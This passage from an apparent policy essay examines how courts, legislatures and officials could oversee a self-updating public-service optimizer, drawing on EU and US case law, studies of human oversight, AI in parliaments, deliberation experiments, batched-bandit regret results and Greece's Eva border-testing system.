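Scholars disagree about how much machine learning the Court prohibited. Kuşkonmaz (2026), in *The Never-Ending Story of PNR Profiling and Surveillance of Movement*, interprets the ruling as allowing only coded rules that people have designed. Thönnes (2022), in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, argues that, strictly speaking, the Court banned only those self-learning algorithms that change their criteria with no human involvement or are too opaque for a court to review. Thönnes warns that security agencies could get around the ban by choosing forms of machine learning that alternate between automatic adjustment and human correction. Janneke Gerards, in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), calls the relevant passage of the ruling "rather ambiguous" and thinks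 it may permit machine learning under very strict conditions.

The narrow interpretation fits paragraph 194 better, because the words "without human intervention or review" would be unnecessary if the Court had meant to exclude all machine learning. But the Court's concern about opacity would still apply to a model that an official had approved without understanding it, so the ruling may require more than approval.

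The Court also did not specify what the people who check matches must do. Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula, in Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023), note that the Court told member states to write clear rules for these checks but gave them little guidance. They doubt that staff facing thousands of false matches can examine each one seriously. They also think the ruling affects other EU measures, including a system for authorizing visitors' travel. Since 2022, much of the argument among governments has been about a different part of the judgment, which concerns the flights within the EU that they may screen. Kuşkonmaz reports that most governments found it technically difficult to select the flights, and that governments are wary of sharing their risk assessments.

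A later case makes it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by adding an official at the end of the process. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), about a German credit-scoring company, the CJEU held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. If an employment service's caseworkers nearly always followed the optimizer, its outputs could therefore count in law as automated decisions.

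The two main rulings would treat four ways of running the service differently. The last column shows the result if a court extended the CJEU's reasoning from passenger screening to public services.

| How the service runs the optimizer | French ruling | European ruling, if extended |
|---|---|---|
| It changes its own rules and decides alone | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| It changes its own rules, and a caseworker decides each case | Not covered | Forbidden |
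| It proposes changes, the agency validates them, and it decides alone | Permitted, if the agency can explain its decisions and meets the other conditions | A person would also have to check decisions that harm someone |
| People set and update the rules, and a caseworker decides | Permitted | Permitted |

### Who could approve an update

Both courts largely left approval to the bodies that run the software. This may satisfy the rule of law, but voters gain little control if the people who want a change also approve it. A more democratic arrangement could give the public or the legislature a role in approval.

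In the United States, agencies usually make regulations through notice and comment. They publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to the important ones and publish a final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. If the comment period also lasted 30 days, each update would take at least two months, so a service that made one change at a time could make at most six updates a year. The law that sets out this procedure exempts public benefits, so an employment service would follow it only if Congress required it or the agency chose to.

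A legislature can require its approval before updates take effect, or it can let them take effect unless it votes to veto them. Only required approval would restore the blocking power that the legislature lost when the optimizer was introduced, because a veto needs a majority against the update.

The US Constitution limits this choice. For decades Congress wrote laws that let one of its houses cancel an agency's decision. Under one such law, the House of Representatives passed a resolution reversing immigration officials' decision to let Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, remain in the country. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that this veto was unconstitutional. It held that the resolution altered people's legal rights and was therefore legislation, which has to pass both houses and go to the president for signature.

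Congress can still block an agency's rule by passing a law, and since 1996 it has had a faster procedure for doing so. But presidents seldom sign laws that cancel their own agencies' rules, so Congress has used the procedure mostly soon after the presidency has changed parties. *Chadha* does not prevent Congress from requiring that a new law approve each update before it takes effect. That would give Congress full control, but it would have to pass a law for every update.

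### Green's evidence on human oversight

All these arrangements depend on people's ability to judge what the software proposes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies from around the world, including laws, bills and guidance documents, that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasize the official's discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concluded that the evidence does not support any of these approaches.

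People often defer to software even when they have evidence that it is wrong. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. When people overrule an algorithm, they often make matters worse. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining how an algorithm works does not reliably help and can make people trust bad advice more. Training reduces the tendency to defer but does not eliminate it.

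This pattern is fairly consistent, but it has exceptions. Green cites a study in which staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a child-welfare tool's errors. People also do better if they have to record their own judgment before they see the software's output.

Green also objects that human oversight makes poor algorithms look acceptable and moves the blame to junior staff. Austria's public employment service promoted an algorithm for allocating help to jobseekers as objective and precise. When people criticized it, the agency described it as only a "second opinion" that staff would review. An agency that makes both claims can take credit for the software's successes while blaming caseworkers for its mistakes.

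This is strong evidence against relying on a caseworker to correct each decision, but weaker evidence against approving each version. Most of the studies concern people who judge one case at a time, often quickly. Someone reviewing an update can compare how the old and new versions treat thousands of clients, ask for more tests and take several days. Green is more hopeful about control by institutions, and proposes that agencies get approval before they adopt an algorithm.

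Under this proposal, an agency would first have to justify the algorithm in a written report, showing that it is reliable and that the decision does not need too much individual judgment. If staff were to supervise the algorithm, the agency would also need experiments showing that they could do so effectively. The public or a democratically accountable body would then review the report. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to publish a report and win a city council vote before they use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could use notice and comment.

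A council adopts a policy once and can reasonably debate that decision for an evening. Under the strict view, a human would also have to approve every later version.

### Whether 208 approvals would become a formality

If the service kept updating every week, approval would probably become a formality. Suppose an official receives each new version with a comparison showing that 300 of the week's 5,000 clients would get different help. Reading all 300 files at ten minutes each would take 50 hours, so she reads a random 30, which takes five. If the new version makes a serious mistake in one in ten of the changed cases, she has about a 96% chance of finding at least one. If the rate is one in fifty, she has about a 55% chance of finding none. These figures assume that she recognizes every mistake in the files she reads, which Green's evidence makes doubtful. After a hundred harmless versions,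 she may also stop reading the full 30.

Legislatures would not necessarily do better. In Britain, ministers put many regulations before Parliament for approval or possible veto, but the House of Commons last rejected one in 1979. When the US House of Representatives voted against Chadha, it acted on six people's cases without a debate or a recorded vote, and members had not received the text beforehand.

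The best reply is that there can be far fewer than 208 approvals, because the strict view restricts only what the optimizer applies to people. The software could keep learning every week and submit a new version every six months, which would mean eight approvals in a four-year term. An official with the same five hours a week could then spend 130 hours on each version and read 780 files instead of 30. Parliament could hold a hearing and a vote on each version. If approval takes effort, the agency also has a reason to drop small changes of doubtful value and to test the others properly.

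Having to get approval can influence an agency even if approval is nearly always given. Ministers who expect to lose a vote can withdraw or rewrite a regulation, so the absence of defeats in the Commons does not prove that its approval is worthless. But there would also be no defeats if members approved everything unread. A better test would be how often the agency changed or withdrew a version after questions from the people who had to approve it.

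Releasing fewer versions would also cause problems. Clients would wait longer for improvements, and a harmful version could stay in use for months. The service could reduce this danger by letting officials immediately restore an earlier, already approved version. Six months of changes in one package would be harder to judge than one week's, and members might accept a bad change to get several good ones. The agency could put the largest changes to separate votes.

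Parliament might instead vote only on changes to the objective or the budget and let a named official approve refits. This is more practical and still follows the strict view if the official examines each new version. A pre-authorized change plan relaxes control further by letting refits that pass an automatic test take effect without anyone looking at them. The French Council required the agency to validate an algorithm's revisions, and the European Court objected to changes "without human intervention or review". Approving a plan in January may not count as reviewing a change that the software makes in June. To be safe under both rulings, a service would have an official check each refit before it took effect and record the reasons for accepting it.

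## The view that legislatures and courts should use AI to keep up

An official with five hours a week can read only 30 of the 300 files that a new version changes. Supporters of a fifth view would give her software that reads all 300, and would give similar tools to the parliamentary committee that oversees the service and the judges who hear clients' appeals. They accept that policy will keep changing quickly and want the institutions that control it to speed up too. AI can already do much of the reading, searching and drafting, but it helps much less with reaching agreement, which takes a large part of a legislature's time.

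### Glezos on fear of speed

The political theorist Simon Glezos disagrees with Scheuerman's account of why speed favours the executive. After moving to the United States in 2002, Glezos saw the government use the apparent pace of the threat from Iraq to avoid public debate about going to war. In an interview, *Politics and Speed Today* (Torres and Glezos, 2021), Glezos argues that authoritarian politics comes less from the practical limits of democratic institutions than from resentment of an uncertain world. Rapid change unsettles people, and some lose patience with debate and compromise, and want a leader who offers certainty. But fast technologies can also help citizens and legislators deliberate.

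If Glezos is right, a legislature can work in a fast society, and better tools might help it do so. But the tools would not remove the resentment. A parliament that used AI to approve new welfare rules every week might keep up with the optimizer, yet voters might still feel that the rules are always changing.

### Laws that update themselves

Some legal scholars would have legislatures keep up by writing laws that adapt on their own. Lawmakers now usually choose between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 60 miles an hour, is clear but fits some situations badly. A standard, such as a duty to drive reasonably, is more flexible, but people have to guess what a judge will consider reasonable. Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predict a third form, the micro-directive. The legislature sets a goal, machines translate it into a vast catalogue of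 simple commands, and each person receives the command that fits the situation. The commands adapt without further action by a legislature or court, so a driver might see a limit of 52 on a wet evening and 64 on a dry morning.

Micro-directives partly meet Fuller's demand that people know a rule before they act, since a driver can obey a speed limit shown on the dashboard. They are less helpful to people who have to plan ahead. An unemployed woman could learn each Monday how many jobs to apply for that week, but not whether the course she is about to start will still count as job-seeking in March.

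*Artificially Intelligent Regulation* (Cuéllar and Huq, 2022) examines the political effects of such laws. Cuéllar and Huq imagine a pollution standard that a legislature enacts as a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error to raise a score. The algorithm would adjust its targets as factories and their customers changed their behaviour. They see two main gains for legislators. First, as Coglianese and Lehr also noted, an algorithm needs a precisely stated goal, which the public can then argue about. Second, the law can respond to events that nobody foresaw, which is useful to a Congress that can act only when both houses and the president agree.

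The algorithm would also leave less discretion to regulators, who may be lazy or too close to the industry they regulate. Legislators would still depend on the engineers who design it and the people who supply its data, so an industry could try to influence those two groups instead.

A law that updates itself would give the majority that enacted it more power over later legislatures. Normally, a parliament has limited control over how officials apply its laws in later years, and its successors can change course through budgets and pressure on agencies. Cuéllar and Huq think self-updating laws could be good for democracy, because voters pay most attention when a law passes and could judge their representatives by it. They also warn that a coalition could go on governing through its algorithm long after losing power. If a majority that favoured quick job placements wrote that aim into the employment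 service's optimizer in 2027, a divided parliament in 2032 would be stuck with it, and the optimizer would keep finding better ways to pursue a goal that might no longer have majority support.

### The programme in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has the most developed official plan for using AI to keep laws up to date. Its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office on 14 April 2025, according to BSA Law's *Smart Legislation With Human Oversight* (2025). The office is to run a system that links federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. The system would track the daily effects of laws on people and the economy and propose amendments to the cabinet, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem*.

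In January 2026, the UAE government published a white paper on the system, written with the AI company Presight and the consultancy PwC. It describes a "digital twin", a live model of the country's laws that would simulate the social and economic effects of changing them and measure whether a new law was working (UAE Government, 2026). Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* notes that policymakers could use these measurements to make "local adjustments" to existing laws. That would bring the programme close to a policy optimizer, except that a person would approve each adjustment. The white paper prioritizes clear and coherent law over faster lawmaking.

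Most of this is still a plan. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the minister responsible, Maryam Al Hammadi, said the government was developing the system and hoped to offer it to government agencies, legislators and legal specialists in 2027. The government has also revised 90% of federal legislation, which UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026) presents as groundwork for the system rather than a result of it. A separate tool is further along. In September 2026 the cabinet approved the use of 32 AI assistants to analyse policies and laws and follow up ministers' decisions, according to Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (2026).

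The best-known claim about the programme is that it will make lawmaking up to 70% faster. This figure was a forecast in April 2025, and Al Hammadi still described it as a target 19 months later. Even if the UAE reaches it, a similar gain would not let a parliament keep pace with the employment service. An amendment that now takes 18 months would take about five and a half months, and the service would go through 23 versions in that time.

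Officials have consistently promised human control. The UAE Government's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025) assigns the approval and issuing of regulations to human legislators, and the white paper promises a human decision at "every critical point". Al Hammadi said that if an AI agent issues business licences, for example, applicants must be able to find out who is responsible and object to a wrong or biased decision. Nobody can yet judge how well these safeguards work, because the main system is not in general use.

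The UAE is also an unusual place to test them. It has no political parties. The rulers of its seven emirates appoint half the members of the Federal National Council and select the citizens who may elect the other half, and the council can advise on laws but not block them. If the programme succeeds, it will show that software can find contradictions among thousands of laws and draft amendments that lawyers accept, both of which would be useful in a democracy. But it will show little about how much time an elected parliament would save, because the UAE's cabinet does not have to win over an opposition or hold a coalition together.

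The system also belongs to the cabinet, so ministers would learn first what effects the laws were having. A democracy that copied this arrangement would widen the executive's advantage over parliament unless the system reported to a parliamentary committee at the same time.

### AI in elected parliaments, agencies and courts

About 88% of parliaments report using AI, according to preliminary figures in the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026). Many of the uses are modest. In the German parliament, about 250 users had transcribed 2,344 hours of meetings with speech-recognition software as of 2025 (Albin, 2026). Committee members now get a record soon after a hearing, which helps with scrutiny and carries little risk.

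Drafting with AI has caused more trouble. Officials at the European Parliament have seen a sharp rise in amendments written with AI, some of which cite laws that do not exist. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* that one member received wrong legal advice from an AI tool, and the Parliament's lawyers needed two days to disprove it. Staff have had to label AI-assisted work since 2024, but members do not have to. The Parliament is preparing new guidelines and building its own AI platform for sensitive work.

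On 12 November 2026, members of the European Parliament voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution that supports using AI to evaluate and simplify EU laws but opposes purely automated political decisions, as The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) reported. California legislator Maggy Krell wants a similar limit in her state's constitution, an amendment that would prohibit AI from replacing human decisions in lawmaking, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026).

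Chile's Chamber of Deputies already requires every official document to carry a colour-coded label showing how much AI contributed, and it bars anyone from citing a fully automated document as an official source, however accurate it is. Rey (2026), in *From Shadow to Institutional AI*, contrasts this with Mauritius, whose National Assembly first set rules for AI and then built a tool that works from its own parliamentary records. Such a tool can look up a bill's status instead of guessing, as a public chatbot may.

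Agencies have the same tools and often more staff to use them. In January 2026, ProPublica's *Government by AI?* reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Officials told staff that a first draft could take 20 minutes, and aimed to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. Britain's government uses a tool called Consult to sort the public's responses to its proposals by theme. The government says that in 2025 Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. That makes it practical to ask the public more often, provided officials read enough responses to notice an argument that fits none of the software's themes.

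Courts have had problems like those in the European Parliament. In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, including false quotations. They later told the Senate that staff members had used AI tools and that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. A court could safely use AI to search a long record of an optimizer's updates, as long as a judge checked the passages that decided the case.

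### Experiments in AI-assisted deliberation

Researchers have also tested whether AI can help people agree. The best-known experiment used the "Habermas Machine", named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. In small groups, people in Britain each wrote an opinion on a political question. One language model drafted several group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings to choose a statement, the members criticized it, and the system revised it.

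Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, and the revised statements reflected minority criticisms. However, the human mediators were other participants rather than professionals. Participants also did not have to live with the result, and it is much easier to agree on a paragraph about childcare policy than on whose childcare budget to cut.

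Later projects involved people with more at stake. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a project with about 138 people from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. Participants answered questions and voted on each other's answers, and language models helped turn the most widely supported ideas into joint statements. At least 84% of participants on each side agreed with the final statements, which included demands to world leaders. The result is impressive for such a bitter conflict, but the participants already worked for peace, and the process took about four months even with AI.

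A project in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, reached many more people in early 2025. Nearly 8,000 residents proposed ideas for the area's future and cast about a million votes on them, and Google's software summarized the results. Of the nearly 4,000 ideas, 2,370 had the agreement of more than 80% of those who voted on them. But residents could support as many ideas as they liked, without having to choose between them under a budget. The employment service's regional councils could use the same method to find out what clients wanted, but they would still have to decide what to give up for it.

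People may also be reluctant to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,850 Germans about the same deliberative tasks, described as run by either AI or humans. Respondents were less willing to join the AI-run versions and expected the discussion to be worse. If people who distrust AI stay away, a council's conclusions will mostly reflect everyone else's views.

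### What faster drafting leaves slow

The main objection to this view is that drafting is only part of lawmaking. People also have to form opinions, bargain and consent, and software cannot do this for them. The European Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, told members that drafting an amendment with AI cannot replace "the constructive debate with a colleague" (Griera, 2026, *Metsola tells MEPs not to rely on AI when drafting laws*). A member who has to persuade a colleague learns what the colleague's voters would object to, and both may change their minds.

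The earlier example shows how much this limits the gain. The minister replied to the committee 34 weeks after the optimizer shifted money from courses to subsidies. Suppose research and drafting took 12 of those weeks, and hearings, negotiation among the parties and the minister's deliberations took the other 22. If AI cut the research and drafting time by 70%, the whole process would still take about 26 weeks. If AI did that work instantly, the process would take 22.

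Quick drafting with AI can slow a legislature down, because someone has to read all the drafts. The European Parliament's lawyers lost two days to a piece of advice that the software probably wrote in seconds. A minister could also use AI to send a committee hundreds of well-written pages about every update. Bromo, Gambacciani and Pinto suggest in *Call for Papers on Artificial Intelligence in Parliament* that AI may reduce the gap in resources between parliaments and governments. The gap could just as easily grow if ministries bought better tools and kept the best data to themselves.

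If parliament has AI read the updates too, that AI may miss the same problems as the software it oversees. Suppose the optimizer starts sending people with poor literacy to a monthly check-in, and they stop answering the client survey. A monitoring program that relies on the survey will miss the harm for the same reason the optimizer did. Buying the monitor from a different company may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes. A monitor with different data, such as tax records of who found work, would probably be a better check than a second model reading the same survey.

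### Alerts for the few updates that matter

Supporters of AI oversight can reply that legislators do not need to debate every update. Software could compare each new version with the last and alert a committee only when the change was large or harmed a particular group. Cuéllar and Huq propose "tripwires" of this kind to catch abuses of coercive power, corruption and violations of people's rights. Committee members could then spend their limited time holding hearings and bargaining, at their usual pace, over the few updates that raised a political question.

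Suppose 10 of the 208 updates in a parliamentary term deserve attention. A monitor that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others would send the committee about 19 alerts over the term, or roughly five a year. Nine of the 19 would be justified. A committee could easily handle that. But if the government ran 100 such programmes, parliament would receive about 475 alerts a year, more than half of them false. It would need either a much more accurate monitor or a way to rank the alerts, and ranking them would involve political choices about whose losses matter most.

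Parliament should therefore set the triggers itself. It might ask for an alert whenever an update changes the help given to more than 3% of clients, or cuts the share of disabled clients on courses by more than a tenth. A separate alert would have to be based on the total change since parliament last approved the policy. The alerts should go to opposition members as well as the minister, since a governing party has little reason to publicize the failures of its own programme.

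Alerts alone would not let parliament block a change. The law would also have to suspend each flagged update until parliament approved it. Members would then vote about 19 times in a term instead of 208, and the other updates would take effect immediately. This would still fall short of the strict view, because no person would approve the unflagged updates, but parliament would control most of the large updates.

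The arrangement also depends on always leaving some work to people. Rey reports that Mark Egge, a speaker at a 2026 conference of US state legislatures, wanted the amount of human review to vary with the stakes of each decision. Under that approach, people might review less and less as they came to trust the software. The POPVOX Foundation, an American group that advises legislatures, would let AI help monitor government but leave voting, signing and authenticating official records to people, however good the software became.

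The committee's staff would need to check the monitor as well. Each year they could examine five randomly chosen unflagged updates by hand, using records that neither the optimizer nor the monitor had seen. If two of the five mattered, the committee would know that the monitor was missing far more important updates than the supplier had promised. To address a related failure, Cuéllar and Huq suggest that the law behind an algorithm could lapse if the algorithm failed a regular audit for bias. They would also create a federal agency to test and audit such tools, so that committees would not each have to find their own engineers.

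## What is lost by making policy wait for review

The loss to clients while a better version of a policy awaits approval depends mainly on how fast the world changes. If the best policy stays the same, clients lose little when updates happen only at a few well-timed reviews instead of constantly. If the best policy can change suddenly, the loss grows with the time between reviews. Both results come from a mathematical model called the multi-armed bandit.

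### The bandit model

The name comes from slot machines. A gambler faces several machines that pay out at different average rates, and can learn a machine's rate only by playing it. In the employment service, the machines are the four kinds of help, and each client is one play.

Regret is the total benefit lost by not using the best available policy from the start. If T is the number of decisions and μ* is the average result of the best option, regret is Tμ* minus the sum of the average results of the options chosen. Suppose the service scores life satisfaction from 0 to 1, so that 7 out of 10 counts as 0.7. If the best kind of help produces an average of 0.70 and another produces 0.65, each client who gets the second kind adds 0.05 to regret.

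In the basic model, the gambler learns from every play before making the next. Many real programmes must make a batch of decisions before they can use any of the results. Clinical trials work this way, and they were the main motivation for *Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2016), which calculates how much is lost when there are only a few batches.

Suppose a service has a million decisions to make, about four years' worth, in two batches, and can review its policy once, between them. It splits the first n clients evenly between two options and gives everyone else the one that did better. With n results it can detect a difference of roughly 1/√n. If the true difference is large, most of the loss comes from the first batch and is at most about n. If the difference is slightly too small to detect, the service may choose the worse option for everyone else and lose about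 1,000,000/√n. A larger first batch raises the first loss and lowers the second. The two are equal at n = 10,000, where each is about 10,000.

Perchet and colleagues found that the lowest regret a service can guarantee with M batches grows as T^(1/(2−2^(1−M))), up to logarithmic factors. The table shows this rate for T = 1 million decisions, without constants.

| Batches | Reviews between batches | Order of regret | Average loss per client, on the 0–10 scale |
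|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2,700 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 3 | 1,600 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 4 | 1,250 | 0.013 |
| No limit | After every decision | 1,000 | 0.01 |

The second review reduces the loss far more than all later ones combined. The constants could make every figure several times larger, so the table is more reliable for comparing rows than for estimating the loss a real service would suffer. Perchet and colleagues also ran simulations, some with data from a real clinical trial, and their policies did well with very few batches.

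*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extends the result to any number of options. Regret grows with the square root of that number, so it would be about 1.4 times as large for four kinds of help as for two. The paper also proves that no method can do much better with the same number of batches. A stricter standard requires a much smaller loss when one option is clearly the best. To meet it, the number of batches has to grow roughly with the logarithm of T, which is about 14 for a million decisions, still far fewer than 200. *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (2026) proves a similar limit for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a client has found a job.

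### When the reviews should happen

These results assume well-chosen review dates, and the best dates are very unevenly spaced. For four batches and a million decisions, Gao and colleagues' formula puts the first review after about 1,585 decisions. Each later review comes after 1,585 times the square root of the number of decisions made by the previous review, so the second and third come after about 63,000 and 398,000 decisions. At 5,000 decisions a week, the three reviews fall within the first week, near week 13 and near week 80.

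The early review catches large mistakes before they harm many people, and the later ones settle smaller differences, which take many more results to detect. The next table compares this schedule with four equal batches, reviewed every 50 weeks. It assumes that the service splits clients evenly between two options until a review shows a difference larger than the margin of error. It also assumes that answers arrive immediately and have a standard deviation of 2 points.

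| True difference between the options | Satisfaction points lost, unequal dates | Satisfaction points lost, equal dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 800 | 125,000 |
| 0.1 points | 3,200 | 12,500 |
| 0.02 points | 4,000 | 2,500 |

Yearly reviews do slightly better when the options are almost the same, but then the choice between them makes little difference. When one option is much worse, 125,000 people receive it if the legislature waits a year for its first review.

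Gao and colleagues proved that choosing each review date in light of the results so far helps very little in the worst case. Dates are harder to choose when the best option varies from client to client. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) proves that if nobody knows in advance how hard it is to tell the options apart, any schedule must be wrong for at least one level of difficulty. Parliament cannot avoid this problem by hiring better statisticians, but it can schedule an extra review or two.

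Software can also treat people differently between reviews, even when reviews are rare. *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates* (Yu and Oh, 2026) studies software that sees each person's characteristics but can learn from outcomes only at a few fixed times. It mentions human validation as one reason for such a limit. If conditions are stable, the number of updates needed for near-optimal results grows as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of decisions, which is less than three for a million decisions, ignoring constant factors. Between updates, the software still records which kinds of people it has seen and which options it gave them, and it explores more where it knows least.

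For the employment service, this would let officials approve each refit while the software kept choosing help case by case. But the help a client gets could depend on who registered before her, even though the approved model had not changed. The officials would need to approve the method of exploration as well as the model.

Infrequent review depends on good records. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (2026) points out that earlier research on batches usually let the software keep unlimited information between updates. As its title suggests, software can manage with few updates or little memory, but not both. If a privacy rule made the service delete most of its client data each month, reviewers in week 80 would have much less information to work with.

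### When the best policy changes

All these figures assume that the best option stays best. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2020) shows how much depends on this assumption, using an example with two options that are both useless at first. At a random moment, one becomes perfect and stays that way, but the service cannot react until the batch ends. On average, half the batch remains when the change happens, and the service gets about half of those decisions wrong because it does not know which option has improved.

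When T decisions are divided into B batches, the loss is of order T/B, whatever dates the service chooses. For a million decisions, T/B is 250,000 with four batches and 5,000 with 200. The proof includes a constant factor of one quarter, so it gives losses of 62,500 and 1,250. The result holds even if only one change is possible.

The same reasoning applies to changes smaller than a jump from useless to perfect. If one kind of help suddenly becomes half a point better on the satisfaction scale, about 62,500 clients would miss out on the improvement under four equal batches, and about 1,250 under weekly updates. In a stable world, going from four batches to unlimited updating reduced regret only from 1,600 to 1,000.

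The possibility of a sudden change also reverses the advice about when to hold reviews, because the expected loss then depends on the sum of the squares of the batch lengths, which is smallest when the batches are equal. Reviews near weeks 1, 13 and 80 leave a final batch of 120 weeks, and the expected loss in Esfandiari and colleagues' example is about 120,000, almost twice that of equal batches. A legislature that does not know whether such a change will happen could combine the two schedules. Holding reviews in weeks 1 and 13 and then every six months would reduce the expected loss from a sudden change to about 31,000, but would take nine reviews in four years.

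Change can also be gradual. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) limits the total movement in the options' average results to V. It proves that with K options and T decisions, even software that updates after every decision must lose at least on the order of (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). With four kinds of help and a total movement of half the scale over a million decisions, this is about 12,600, compared with 2,000 in a stable world.

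This loss occurs however often the software updates, because recent results alone are too few to be reliable and some older results are out of date. Waiting for review adds a further loss, which by a rough calculation is of the order of V times the number of decisions in each batch. In this example, the further loss would be 2,500 for weekly updates, 10,000 for monthly ones and 125,000 for yearly ones. Monthly reviews would bring the total to nearly twice the unavoidable loss, and yearly reviews to about eleven times.

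Software designed to track changes also has drawbacks. One popular method looks only at a sliding window of recent results. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves that this method can lose considerably more than the best possible method even if conditions change only once.

Tests on real data also show that an agency can update a policy often and still learn less than it would from a simple experiment. *AExGym* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) built 241 test settings from experiments at the online clothing retailer ASOS, where conditions shift naturally over time. It compared adaptive methods, which move people towards promising options, with a fixed, equal split. In one set of tests, every adaptive method was worse than the equal split at finding the best option. In another, one method did much better than the equal split when it updated after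 every person, but worse when it had to work in batches. These tests measured how well each method identified the best option, not how much people lost along the way, so they do not contradict the regret results.

### Greece's border tests

From 6 August 2020 until about the end of October, Greece's Eva system chose which arriving travellers to test for the coronavirus at 40 airports, seaports and land crossings. Delay was harmful because the infection rate among travellers from any country could rise within days. Greece could test only about 17% of arriving households in the peak season, and roughly two travellers in a thousand were infected.

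Even this very fast system worked in batches. Laboratories returned results within 24 to 48 hours, and the software re-estimated infection rates and allocated tests every day. Once a week it regrouped travellers into types, mostly by country and region. It discarded results more than 16 days old because infection rates changed so quickly. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues explain in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* that they fixed each day's allocation in advance because remote ports lacked reliable internet connections.

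Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, estimated how many infected travellers other policies would have found. They reweighted Eva's results according to how likely each policy was to test each type of traveller. In August and September, Eva caught 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies based on each country's public figures for cases, deaths or positive tests. In October, when fewer people arrived and Greece could test a larger share of them, Eva caught 1.09 to 1.14 times as many as the policies based on public figures.

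These gains are large, but they do not measure the value of updating daily instead of monthly. They come from comparing Eva with random testing, which does not target anyone, and with targeting based on public figures, which describe a country's whole population, not its travellers. The researchers did not compare Eva with a version that updated less often.

The researchers came closest to estimating the effect of delay when they studied a different decision, Greece's "grey-listing" of some countries, which required travellers from them to show a negative test before arrival. Public case figures often lagged about nine days behind infections among travellers, so the researchers asked what would have happened if Greece had grey-listed the same countries nine days later. They estimated that acting earlier kept out additional infected travellers equal to 6.7% of the number Eva detected at the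 border in the peak season.

Eva suggested countries to grey-list, a task force discussed them, and the prime minister's office gave final approval. Greece also had to decide a week ahead so that travellers had notice, but the early warnings were still useful after that week. Officials wanted to keep some flexibility, and the researchers found it hard to get them to state exactly how they would trade infections against lost tourism. So Greece let software allocate tests daily within limits that officials set, but kept people in charge of the decision that could stop someone from travelling.

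### When results take six months

Eva could update daily because it had its test results within two days. The employment service asks clients about their life satisfaction six months after they register. By the time it hears from the first week's clients, it has assigned about 130,000 more people without knowing how any of them will fare.

Weekly updates are much less valuable when results take six months to arrive. In one of their proofs, Esfandiari and colleagues treat a batch as a delay, because the service learns each result at most one batch late. By the same reasoning, a six-month delay gives a weekly optimizer roughly the same guarantee as a service with only eight batches in four years. Weekly updating still has some advantage. If a kind of help stops working in week 60, the first bad answers arrive in week 86, and a weekly optimizer can begin to respond then. A service that reviews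 its policy every six months might not respond until week 112.

To learn faster, the optimizer would have to use a proxy, an early measure expected to predict the later one, such as clients' satisfaction after two weeks or their attendance at appointments. But a training course may make people less satisfied at first, because it is tiring and postpones their next wage, and more satisfied later, when they have a better job. An optimizer that used the two-week satisfaction scores would start moving people off the courses in the third week. It could do so for almost six months before the real results revealed the mistake, and its statistical confidence in the wrong conclusion would grow every week.

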